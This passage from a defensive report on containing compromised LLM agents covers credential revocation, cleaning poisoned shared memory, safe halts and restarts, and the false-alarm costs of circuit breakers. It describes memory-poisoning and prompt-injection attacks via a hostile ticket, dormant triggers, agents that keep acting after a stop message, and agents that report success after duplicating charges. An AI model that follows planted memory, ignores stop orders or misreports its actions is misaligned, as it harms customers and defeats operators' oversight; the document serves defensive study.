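2. List every key, account and role assignment it has created since the earliest time it might have been compromised.
3. Revoke each of these, then list what it created in turn.
4. Stop when a search finds nothing new.

The search should also cover permission policies, small cloud programs and sessions from linked identity systems. Rapid7's *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* notes that attackers hide their access in these places as well as in keys, and that it can survive there after the defenders consider the incident closed. It is far easier to deny agents the right to create credentials than to search for hidden access afterwards. The support desk's reading agent doesn't need that right, and without it the search would be short.

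### Keys held at other companies

Revocation is harder when another company issued the credential or holds it. If the support desk uses an outside email service, its operators depend on that service to stop accepting the key. They can measure the delay in advance by deleting a test key and timing how long it keeps working, as Leon did with a Google key.

A single theft does more damage when the stolen credentials give access to many customers' accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise campaign to Storm-0940. The attackers' agents used four application credentials to make more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. They tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts in all, and Huntress counted more than 300 where they succeeded.

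ConnectWise disabled its own connections, but it could not tell what had changed inside each customer's account. Customers had to check for newly added credentials and permissions themselves, and they temporarily could not make or restore backups, according to Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*. The 2025 theft of OAuth tokens from Salesloft's Drift application also exposed many companies through one supplier. Customers should be able to disable a supplier's application themselves, without waiting for the supplier to notice the attack.

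### How short should a credential's lifetime be?

Short credential lifetimes reduce exposure, but they make every agent depend on frequent renewal. If the issuer fails, agents lose access as their credentials expire. If each agent renews its credential halfway through its lifetime, as common SPIFFE software does, its current credential has between half and all of its lifetime left when the credential is stolen or the issuer fails.

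| Lifetime | A revoked credential works for | Issuer outage that causes no harm | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 to 24 hours | Up to 12 hours | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 0.6 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 to 5 minutes | Up to 2.5 minutes | 6.7 |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from one hour to five minutes cuts the longest delay in revocation by 55 minutes. However, a three-minute issuer outage, which nobody would otherwise notice, then starts to disconnect healthy agents. A five-minute lifetime is therefore reasonable only with a very reliable issuer, ideally one that runs in several places. Keeping a long-lived spare credential for emergencies would reduce the risk from an outage, but an attacker could steal it.

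A better compromise is to use different checks for different actions. The support desk could use one-hour tokens and have the records server check the token with the issuer before each refund. Revocation would then stop refunds immediately, but someone with a stolen token could still look up customer accounts for up to an hour. If the issuer went down, refunds would stop but other work would continue. If the desk's operators worried more about theft of records, they could add the same check to large data requests.

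### Proposals for agent identity

The US standards agency NIST has warned that fixed API keys and long-lived bearer tokens do not prove who is presenting them. According to Biometric Update, NIST recommends issuing agents' credentials on demand, limiting each to its intended recipient, and making it valid only as long as necessary. Because of the recipient limit, a records server would reject a stolen token meant for a mail server, which makes it harder for an attacker to move between systems even before anyone detects the theft.

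Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them. With these, the cloud platform authenticates the application, so developers have no secret to store in their code. This would have removed the kind of secret the agent found on GitHub. But an attacker who controls the application can still obtain tokens through it.

Budzyn and colleagues propose a more elaborate system for agents that belong to different organisations. Each agent has a permanent identifier and receives separate credentials for each task. A shared ledger, which only approved members can operate, records the status of the identifiers and credentials. When monitoring detects a compromise, a program on the ledger either replaces the agent's keys or deactivates its identifier and revokes all its credentials. This could help with keys held at other companies, because one action would cover all of them. But each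 company would still have to check the ledger before accepting a credential, and a false alarm would also cut the agent off everywhere. Within a single company, an ordinary status service could do the same job and would be much simpler.

Binding a token to a private key makes a stolen token useless by itself. Under DPoP, an OAuth extension from 2023, the agent signs a proof for each request with its private key, and the service rejects the token without that proof. An attacker could also steal the key, unless hardware keeps it from leaving the agent's machine. Even with such hardware, an attacker who controls the agent can make it sign requests, but only while they can reach the machine, so isolating the machine prevents new signatures.

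## How is poisoned memory isolated and cleaned?

A false note in the shared memory holds no credential and sends no messages, so isolating agents and revoking credentials both leave it in place. Suppose the support desk's reading agent saved the note "refunds to new cards need no identity check this month" before the breaker cut the agent off. The operators replace the agent, issue a new credential and restart the desk. When the next refund request arrives, the restarted account agent finds the note in the memory and follows it.

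Memory systems do little to prevent this. They usually rank entries by similarity to the current task, and *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking does not take trust into account.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often malicious content planted in an agent's memory stays there and later causes harm. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. In one session, the agent met the malicious content in a file or a request. In a later session, an ordinary user set a harmless task on a related subject. On average, the content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent went on to recall it in 76.1%, adopt it in 53.7% and cause the intended harm in 50.3%. Storage and retrieval therefore filtered out very little. The later tasks gave the agent a reason to look up the content, so the rates would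 probably be lower in everyday use.

Agents that save less to memory are somewhat safer. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often with OpenClaw than with Hermes, another agent program that saves more freely, when both used the same model. The gap was smaller in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where attacks succeeded in about 47% of cases with OpenClaw and 53% with Hermes.

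### Six steps

Once there is reason to suspect a memory partition, the repair goes as follows:

1. Stop all writes to the partition, including those by programs that summarise or synchronise it.
2. Block agents from reading it.
3. Find the first bad entry.
4. Trace everything derived from that entry.
5. Restore a snapshot (a saved copy of the whole partition) from before the first bad entry.
6. Replay the trusted entries written since then.

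A breaker can do the first two automatically within seconds. The others may take hours, and agents could be allowed to keep reading the memory in the meantime. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this option in *MEMOREPAIR* on ordinary deletions and corrections. Repairs took about half as long without a block on reading, but every affected entry stayed in use until the repair finished.

Finding the first bad entry is difficult because it usually looks normal. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a summary in its own words, which looks like any other note by that agent. It is often easier to start from a known harmful act, such as the false refund, look up which entries the account agent had read, and trace them to their sources.

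### What must be recorded beforehand

The memory service can only support this search if it stored the right details with every entry:

| Detail | Value for the false note | Use in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Reading agent | Finding other entries by a compromised agent |
| Source | The poisoned ticket | Finding other entries based on the same ticket |
| Time | 10:05 | Choosing a snapshot from before the attack |
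| Parent entries | None | Finding summaries, which list the note as a parent |

The service should also log which entries each agent reads, to show which agents the note may have misled.

Agents should not fill in these details themselves, since a compromised agent could give a false source. The service can instead record every entry that an agent read during a session as a parent of whatever it writes afterwards. This flags some clean entries but misses fewer poisoned ones. A digital signature cannot replace this record because it proves only which agent wrote an entry. In the attack that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, an agent summarises a planted entry and signs the summary correctly, so a signature check accepts it. MemLineage copies the "external" label from the planted entry to the summary and blocks sensitive actions that depend on the summary.

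Small gaps in these records can make a repair miss many affected entries, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links between entries, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use after the repair. With 5% removed, 61.8% did.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, also found that recorded origin helped most in recovering a poisoned store, though the test used the author's own format and benchmark. The paper reports that Cognee, one of the memory products it covers, does not expose entry identifiers through its public interface for adding data, so operators cannot delete a single entry from outside. Operators should check for this limitation before they need to delete an entry.

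### Three ways to clean the same partition

Suppose the support desk takes a snapshot at 10:00 and the reading agent writes the false note at 10:05. At 11:00 a program combines the note with seven older ones into two summaries, then deletes those seven to save space. The orchestrator, the account agent and the reply agent each read at least one summary. By 15:00, when the breaker trips, the agents have written 40 legitimate entries, 12 of them after reading a summary.

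| Method | What it removes | What stays false | Legitimate information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the false note | The note | Both summaries | None |
| Delete the note and both summaries | All three false entries | Nothing, if the links are complete | The seven older notes, which survived only in the summaries |
| Restore the 10:00 snapshot | Everything written since 10:00 | Nothing | The 40 later entries, until replay |

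Deleting only the note achieves almost nothing, because all three agents get the false rule from the summaries. Deleting the summaries as well works if the links are complete, but it also removes the seven older notes. Restoring the snapshot brings those notes back, and the operators can then replay 28 of the later entries immediately. They need to check the other 12 because their authors had already read the false rule.

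Rollback with replay is therefore the best choice here, and it works even if some links are missing. If the false note is three weeks old and the desk has thousands of entries to replay, tracing and deleting the derived entries may be better, provided the records are good.

None of the three methods removes the false rule from the agents' current sessions, so the three agents could write it back as soon as the partition accepts writes again. The operators should end those sessions first.

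### What the experiments found

There is good evidence that deleting the source is not enough to clean an agent's memory. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites SkillJack, a study in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill survived deletion of the original poisoned records. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem without an attacker. Six existing memory systems kept using between 70% and 90% of the affected entries after a source entry was deleted.

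The paper's own method withdraws everything derived from the source, which cuts that figure to zero by design if the links are complete. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining information. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the repairable entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, because many entries could not be recomputed without the deleted source. When the operators supplied a corrected source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. If the desk knows the true refund rule, it should therefore replace the false note instead of only deleting it.

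*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repair methods, using GPT-4o agents, on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, a faulty memory had already changed the agent's answer, and the researchers identified the faulty entries for every method. After the repair, the agent answered again, then answered the same request in a new session with the repaired memory. The third column below is calculated from their results.

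| Repair | Correct after repair | Correct again in a fresh session | Legitimate memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Empty the memory | 40.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model choose what to redo | 77.3% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace and replay the affected steps | 85.3% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
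| Replay every step | 84.0% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Emptying the memory did badly because the agent often needed legitimate memories to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues favour tracing and replaying the affected steps, which gave the most correct answers immediately after repair. A breaker's operators should care more about results in a fresh session, where replaying every step did best, at about four times the cost.

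The gap may be smaller for attacks. Most of the recurring failures involved outdated entries, and only 42 of the 150 cases mainly involved poisoned ones. In a second test of 50 cases with poisoned memories, selective replay recovered 68.0%, and 5.9% of the recovered cases failed again.

These tests also provide little evidence about tracing derived memories. In the main test, the method examined 143 candidates, classified 141 as independently supported, and quarantined none. Its rule for independent support is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of an entry. An attacker could probably exploit this by combining a false claim with a genuine one.

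Chen and colleagues instead asked agents to repair their own memory without telling them which entry was false. The agents removed the false content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept every required legitimate memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Results with one memory system, A-MEM, ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent program and the model. An operator therefore cannot infer much from the memory product alone, so testing the actual system is worthwhile.

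PropGuard (Yan and colleagues) and SAIGuard also made memory attacks much less successful. But both were tested on short discussions, so the results are weak evidence of how well they protect memory that agents use for months.

### Snapshots and clean rebuilding

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *ChronoMem* (2026) records every write in a log that agents can add to but not edit. It also saves snapshots of the whole memory, so it can restore an old version without replaying the full log. *MemTxn* (2026) saves the current state before an update and, after a rollback, reopens the database to check that the restored state matches. It starts recovery only when an outside detector triggers it, and a circuit breaker would suit that role.

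A snapshot is only useful if it is clean, and an attacker may have planted the first entry long before anyone noticed. Matsuoka considers a severe version of this problem called "Order 66", in which many agents carry a dormant instruction until a later message activates it. The recommended containment begins with the following measures:

- revoke the credentials of agents and automated programs
- block outgoing traffic
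- turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation
- make shared storage read-only
- isolate affected machines

Operators then quarantine and rebuild everything that persists, including memories, search indexes, summaries, startup files and plugins. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from entries with a recorded origin, because restoring a whole database could bring back the dormant instruction. Operators should keep at least one backup offline or under separate administration, and cleaned agents must not synchronise with uncleaned ones.

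### How finely should memory be divided?

Smaller partitions limit how far an attack spreads and how much a rollback removes. If the desk had spread its 40 later entries evenly over four partitions, rolling back one partition would remove about 10. If only the orchestrator could read the reading agent's notes, the false rule would reach one agent directly instead of three. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning may be more durable than filtering prompts, but they offer no measurements.

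Partitioning memory also leaves agents without information they need. The reply agent might apologise for a delay as if it were the first when the customer has already complained three times. Operators may respond by adding a program that copies summaries between partitions, which lets false notes spread again.

Dividing memory by who may write to it is probably better than dividing it by who may read it. All four agents could read customer notes, while only a person could change the refund rules. Matsuoka similarly recommends keeping facts separate from policies, and rechecking authority whenever a retrieved memory would lead to a consequential action. The false note would then count as a customer note and could not waive the identity check. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a stricter version, in which untrusted entries stay in a separate area and only structured entries with little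 authority can enter trusted memory. It acknowledges that this limits what agents can usefully remember.

### What cleaning cannot undo

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Operators have to correct these separately, for example by asking the bank to reverse the payment. Some actions have no remedy, such as sending customer records to an attacker, who still has them after the memory is restored.

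Rollback can also cause new harm. If the account agent paid a legitimate refund at 13:00 and recorded it only in the shared memory, a rollback to 10:00 erases the record, and the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restored agent often words its request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new. Restoring the agent can also revive an approval it had already used. Operators should therefore keep a list of irreversible actions outside the partition, and the replay should reuse the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

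Some systems also train a model on what their agents have stored, and cleaning the memory does not change that model. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, repairing the memory alone suppressed only 12.5% of the information the model was supposed to forget. Adjusting the model as well raised this to 86.4%.

The remaining option is to delay irreversible actions until someone or something has checked the memories behind them. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, a system that blocks such actions while new memory entries are unconfirmed. At the support desk, this could have stopped the false refund, but it would also have delayed legitimate refunds that depended on recent notes.

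## How are operations halted and restarted safely?

Cleaning a memory partition can take hours, so operators must decide how much of the system to stop in the meantime. They must also handle tasks that the halt leaves half finished and judge when a stopped component is safe to use again.

### From one tool call to the whole system

A halt can cover a single action or every agent in the company. At the support desk, the levels are:

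| Level | What the halt interrupts | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | A single action, such as one refund | The rest of the agent's work on that ticket |
| One session | All of an agent's work on one ticket | The agent's work on other tickets |
| One agent | All of the agent's sessions and waiting tasks | The other agents |
| All agents of one type | Every copy built from the same template | Agents of other types |
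| The whole system | All agents, tool calls and queues | Work that staff do by hand |

Blocking one call disrupts the least, and it may be enough when an uncompromised agent makes a mistake. But TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make things worse. Pausing the session prevents those actions while a person looks at the ticket. If the agent is compromised, all of its sessions are suspect and the whole agent has to stop.

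Suppose the desk runs ten copies of the reading agent. They have the same instructions and read the same kind of ticket, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Entra calls the template for such a group a "blueprint". Microsoft says that every agent made from a blueprint gets its access tokens with credentials configured on the blueprint and inherits the permissions granted to it. If an attacker stole the blueprint's credential, disabling one agent would probably do little, because the attacker could sign in as another. Operators can disable the whole blueprint instead.

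Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* describes the largest halt, a reversible hold on all agent sign-ins in an organisation. Administrators should first run its three policies in a mode that only reports what they would block, and should do so well in advance because nobody will have time during an attack.

Entra's controls do not end programs that are already running, so a full halt also requires stopping them and canceling their queued tasks.

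### Why the stop must come from outside the agent

Models do not always comply when an operator sends the agent a message telling it to stop, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes this among the failures it tests for. The model receives that message as text, alongside whatever the attacker has written.

The stop should work whatever the model does. A gateway can block the agent's tool calls, the host (the machine or platform that runs the agent) can freeze or end its program, and the identity provider can stop issuing it new tokens. But the gateway misses calls that bypass it, the host cannot recall a request that has already been sent, and the identity provider cannot always cancel tokens it has issued. A breaker should therefore use all three where it can.

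The framework, the software that runs the agent's steps and calls its tools, is also an unreliable place to implement the stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six open-source frameworks and found failures. Most of the tests used no language model, so the failures in those tests came from the frameworks.

| What an operator would expect | What happened |
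|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive goes ahead while a run waits for approval | In all five frameworks that ask for approval before acting, another action in the same step went ahead |
| No action happens twice after a run resumes | Two of the five frameworks tested repeated an action |
| Nothing further happens after a cancellation | In all six, at least one kind of tool could still complete its action |
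| Nothing further happens after a timeout | In three of the six, an action was completed after the timeout. In a fourth, the timeout was reported only once the action was complete |

The first failure, in which other actions run while one awaits approval, is the most serious. Suppose an agent asks in one step to pay a refund and to email the customer that the refund is on its way. The framework holds the refund for approval but sends the email. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. A faster operator would not have helped, because the actions finished within the same step that raised the request.

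It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Real models triggered the failure in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written tasks that made it likely. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the failure did not arise by itself, although injected instructions could still cause it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before allowing it to take effect. It holds actions during a pause, refuses those the operator has rejected or cancelled, and recognises repeats. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure in the table and added about a millisecond to each write. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an independent check would be useful. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate.

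### A halt between the charge and the order

Suppose the account agent also sells replacement parts. It charges a customer's card $80 and should then record the order on the records server, but the breaker halts it between the two steps. If the restarted agent begins the task again, the customer pays twice, but if it treats the task as finished, the order is never recorded and the customer receives nothing.

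An agent that retries a charge only after the payment service reports no existing charge can still charge the card twice, because the service may still be processing the first request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured this problem in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply had gone missing, but in 56% when the original request was still in progress.

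Li proves that a delayed charge looks exactly like a lost one until it appears, so any agent that eventually retries a lost charge, however good its judgement, will also retry one that is delayed for long enough. Waiting works only if the service finishes within a known time limit, which few services document. If processing takes at most Δ and a new charge takes up to λ to show in the records, the agent can safely check after Δ + λ. For example, if Δ is 10 minutes and λ is two minutes, the agent must wait 12 minutes.

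A more dependable solution is to make the charge idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The first request includes an idempotency key, a unique label for that charge. If a request with the same key arrives again, the payment service returns the original result without taking more money. When Li made keys available for every write, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it when retrying. Having the gateway create and attach the keys is therefore safer than relying on the model.

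Keys can also expire. If the payment service remembers a key for 24 hours and the desk stays halted for two days, resending the same request creates a new charge. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expired key does not justify a retry. Operators should check expiry times before restarting anything after a long investigation.

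A key prevents the double charge, but it does not show the restarted agent that the order is missing. This requires a durable task log, a record kept outside the agent that survives a crash. The gateway writes one entry before each action, including its key, and another when the result arrives. The last entry then shows how to resume:

| Last entry in the log | State of the task | What to do on restart |
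|---|---|---|
| About to charge | The charge may or may not have happened | Repeat it with the same key, if the key is still valid |
| Charge confirmed | The customer has paid, but there is no order | Record the order and do not charge again |
| About to record the order | The order may or may not exist | Repeat the request with the same key |
| Order confirmed | The task is complete | Nothing |

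Khan also tested Temporal, a workflow engine that keeps this kind of record, and found that it did not repeat a completed action after a restart. However, it did not hold back other actions during a pause, so it does not replace an external gate.

The log shows where the task stopped but not whether it should continue. If the order came from a poisoned ticket, the operators will want to reverse the charge with a compensating action, a later action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the Saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. The pattern splits a long task into steps, each with its own compensating action, and after a failure the system runs those actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the pattern to agents by finding a compensating operation for each tool operation. Operators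 would do well to agree on these pairs before an incident.

Zhu and colleagues note that compensation is a separate operation that can itself fail. The refund therefore needs its own key and log entries. It also needs a working credential, which the account agent loses when the breaker revokes its access. One solution is a separate recovery identity that can only reverse actions listed in the log.

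Some of the repair is also avoidable. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back outside actions until it has validated the whole task. The support desk could similarly prepare the order first and charge the card last, so that a halt before the charge would leave only a draft order to delete.

Some outcomes will remain uncertain. If the payment service checks authority only when it accepts a request, a charge it has already accepted can still go through after the operators revoke the agent's credential. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repetition of any action with an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence of what happened. If the payment service cannot supply that evidence, a person has to decide. The agent's own account cannot replace the evidence, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which Li found a duplicate.

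### AWS's containment sequence

AWS recommends that automatic containment follow a fixed order:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy to the agent's role that denies it everything.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to fallbacks.

The notification prevents one halted agent from causing failures elsewhere. The orchestrator could then send new tickets to an inbox that staff read, instead of assigning them to the halted reading agent and receiving only errors. The fallback should have no more access than the normal route, or an attacker might trip the breaker on purpose to gain the extra access.

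The deny-all policy covers only AWS. If the agent also holds a key for an outside email service, the breaker has to revoke that key separately.

AWS saves the evidence first because investigators could otherwise lose it. Once the agent's calls start to fail, its program may crash and lose its working memory. An attacker may also notice the failures and delete traces. But the attacker keeps full access during the copying. At 23 calls a second, the average rate of the botnet that used leaked model credentials, a 90-second copy would allow about 2,000 more calls.

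Operators can often avoid this choice by having the host freeze the agent's program, which stops it without erasing its memory. The breaker can revoke the credentials at the same moment and copy the memory afterwards. The copying tool needs its own identity, because the deny-all policy would block it if it used the agent's role. Where the host cannot freeze a program, it seems better to revoke first if the agent can move money or read customer records. If the agent reads only public help pages, it is reasonable to save the evidence first, within a time limit of a few seconds.

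Operators need to revoke the agent's credentials even if it has already stopped. The restart that AWS warns about, with the same identity and permissions, can happen by accident. Many hosting platforms automatically restart a crashed program, and the role is usually assigned in the program's settings, so the new copy receives fresh credentials. If the poisoned ticket returned to the queue when the first copy stopped, the new copy will read the same hidden instructions. Operators should also switch off automatic restarts and hold the queue.

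Disabling an identity is usually better than deleting it. Microsoft notes that disabling keeps all the records for an investigation. Deleting a blueprint also deletes every agent made from it, and the deletion becomes permanent after 30 days.

### Deciding to restart

Because a timed half-open trial is unsafe for a component that may be hostile, people have to decide when it can return. A cautious restart would go as follows:

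1. Find the cause, such as the ticket with hidden instructions, and check whether any other component has stored it.
2. Rebuild the component from a configuration that the operators have checked.
3. Issue a new identity and new credentials, leaving the old ones disabled.
4. Give the component limited trial work, with a person approving every outside action.
5. Restore full access in stages, starting with the permissions that could do the least harm.

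A clean trial is weak evidence by itself that an agent is safe. If the agent misbehaves on a share *p* of tickets, the chance that *n* trial tickets all look normal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 3% and *n* = 100, this is about 5%, so a clean trial makes a problem of that size unlikely. With *p* = 1%, the agent would pass 37% of the time. If an instruction takes effect only when a particular message arrives, the agent could pass a trial of any length. A trial can find mistakes in the rebuild, but it cannot replace finding the cause. It should include the original poisoned ticket.

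Sometimes nobody finds the cause and the desk has to reopen anyway. The operators could rebuild every component the attack might have reached, or restart with less access. For example, the reading agent could go on summarising tickets while staff pay all refunds by hand.

The gateway should also release the backlog gradually after a restart. If 30 tickets arrive every hour, a six-hour halt leaves 180 waiting. An agent that worked through them all at once would far exceed its normal rate of calls and might trip the breaker again.

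AWS recommends that more than one person authorise a restoration, to help prevent agents from returning too early. Joint approval also prevents an attacker who steals one administrator's account from restoring the agent. It works only if the second person examines the evidence independently, and the company needs enough approvers that one is always available. The same rule would be a mistake for stopping an agent, because waiting for a second person gives the attacker more time.

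### Drills and containment time

AWS also recommends testing the containment procedure every quarter, including isolation, circuit breakers in dependent workflows and evidence preservation. A good drill would also halt an agent mid-task and restart it, because that is when double charges and lost orders occur.

Drills are the best opportunity to measure containment time. Operators can have a test agent repeat a harmless action every second through every channel and credential it has, then record when the last one succeeds. Suppose the agent starts at 10:00 and the breaker trips at 10:04. The gateway refuses its calls two seconds later and the host freezes it three seconds after that, but an outside email service accepts a copy of its key until 10:16. The containment time is 16 minutes, even though the agent itself stopped after about four.

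Operators should measure these times at the services that receive the actions, because a framework or breaker may report that it has stopped an agent while an action is still going through, as Khan's cancellation tests showed. Delays also vary between attempts, so the slowest result is a better basis for planning than the average. Four drills a year provide little data, but operators could automate the simpler tests, such as revoking a test key, and run them every day.

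### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the start date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

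Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, which probably don't include one used by an ordinary support desk. A manual stop button could be enough, and an automatic breaker is not mandatory. The system must halt in a "safe state", which the article does not define. A halt that leaves a customer charged for an order that nobody recorded would be hard to call safe, so a company would probably also need something like a durable task log.

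## What do false alarms cost, and how can the cost be limited?

Halting a healthy agent stops useful work and prevents no harm. Even an accurate detector will usually raise many more false alarms than real ones, because so few sessions are compromised.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and an attacker compromises one of them. The company's detector catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy ones. On an average day it raises:

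- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only 0.95/(0.95 + 50) ≈ 1.9% of the alarms are real. Most people would guess a much higher share because they think about the 95% and forget how rare compromise is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. The same is true of the 10,000 sessions, where catching every compromised session would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half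 the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one healthy session in 10,500.

Current monitors for agents fall far short of that. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested several on records of coding agents, some of which went rogue partway through a task. The best monitor used a language model to judge each step before the agent carried it out. It caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. In a test set where 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of its alarms would be real. If there were 10,000 runs a day and one was rogue, it would raise about 560 false alarms a day, and 0.17% of its alarms would be real. The 5.6% comes from 6 of 108 clean runs, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Language models generated all the runs.

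A monitor built from 847 fixed patterns did much worse, flagging 77.8% of clean runs. Even in the rogue runs, it fired on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that fall between these two, catching most attacks but firing on 29.3% of harmless runs.

Ordinary security teams seem to have fewer false alarms. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys in which 20% to 32% of alerts were false. The rate is probably lower because real attacks make up a larger share of what these teams monitor, and because the teams have had years to tune their rules.

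### When tripping still pays

A breaker can be worth using even if most of its trips are mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a component is compromised, *L* the loss that a trip would then prevent, and *C* the cost of halting the component if it is healthy. Tripping saves *pL* on average and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *L* is $50,000 and halting one agent costs $500, tripping the breaker is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds about 1%. The detector in the first example meets this threshold, since 1.9% of its alarms are real. Halting one agent for every alarm would prevent about $47,500 of losses a day and waste about $25,000 on false alarms. A system-wide halt that costs $200,000 is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 80%, and using it for every alarm would waste about $10 million a day.

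The best monitor in the tests by Felicia and colleagues would not justify even the $500 halt if one run in 10,000 were rogue. At 0.17%, the response would have to cost less than about $85. This is a good argument for graded responses, with a cheap restriction for weak evidence and a full trip for stronger evidence.

The table lists four responses the support desk might use against its account agent. The amounts are invented. In read-only mode, the agent can look things up but cannot change records or send messages.

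| Response | Cost if the agent is healthy | Loss prevented if it is compromised | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold refunds for a person to check | $50 | $30,000 | 0.17% | – |
| Read-only mode | $150 | $40,000 | 0.37% | 1.0% |
| Isolate, revoke and halt the agent | $500 | $50,000 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Halt the whole desk | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% | Never |

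The last column applies the same formula to the extra cost and the extra loss prevented. At 1.9%, a full trip is better than doing nothing, but read-only mode is better still. Halting the whole desk is never better than halting only the compromised agent, because it prevents no additional loss. If the attack might have reached every agent and halting the desk would prevent $2 million of losses, then above about 9% the halt would be better than doing nothing.

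Few companies know these costs. *Survivor* (2019) describes an intrusion response system that uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of amounts, because reliable figures for assets and past attacks are usually missing. The system then picks the response that reduces availability the least while keeping the service's core functions running.

*SafeSieve* (2025) applies a graded response to groups of language-model agents. It gives suspicious agents a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 in the discussion, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for normal ones, and cuts an agent off only when its cumulative score falls too low. It typically identifies malicious agents within 30 batches of work, which may be fast enough for agents that answer quiz questions but too slow for one that pays refunds.

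### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the cost of a halt only when the component is healthy, although halting a compromised component also interrupts work. Leaving out that second cost is reasonable if operators would have to halt the component later anyway. Otherwise, they should subtract it from *L*, and a $200,000 halt to prevent a $50,000 loss would not be worthwhile however likely the compromise was.

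*L* also shrinks while operators wait for better evidence, because the attacker keeps working. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Hammar and Stadler, in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), treat the choice of when to intervene as an optimal stopping problem and show that the best strategies still use thresholds. A simple threshold is therefore sensible, even if *C*/(*C* + *L*) is not exactly the right value.

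The probability *p* is hard to estimate because a detector's score is not a probability, and attackers may change their behaviour once they learn what trips the breaker. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) avoids estimating how likely an attack is. It finds the thresholds with the lowest false-alarm cost for a given limit on the damage a worst-case attack could do.

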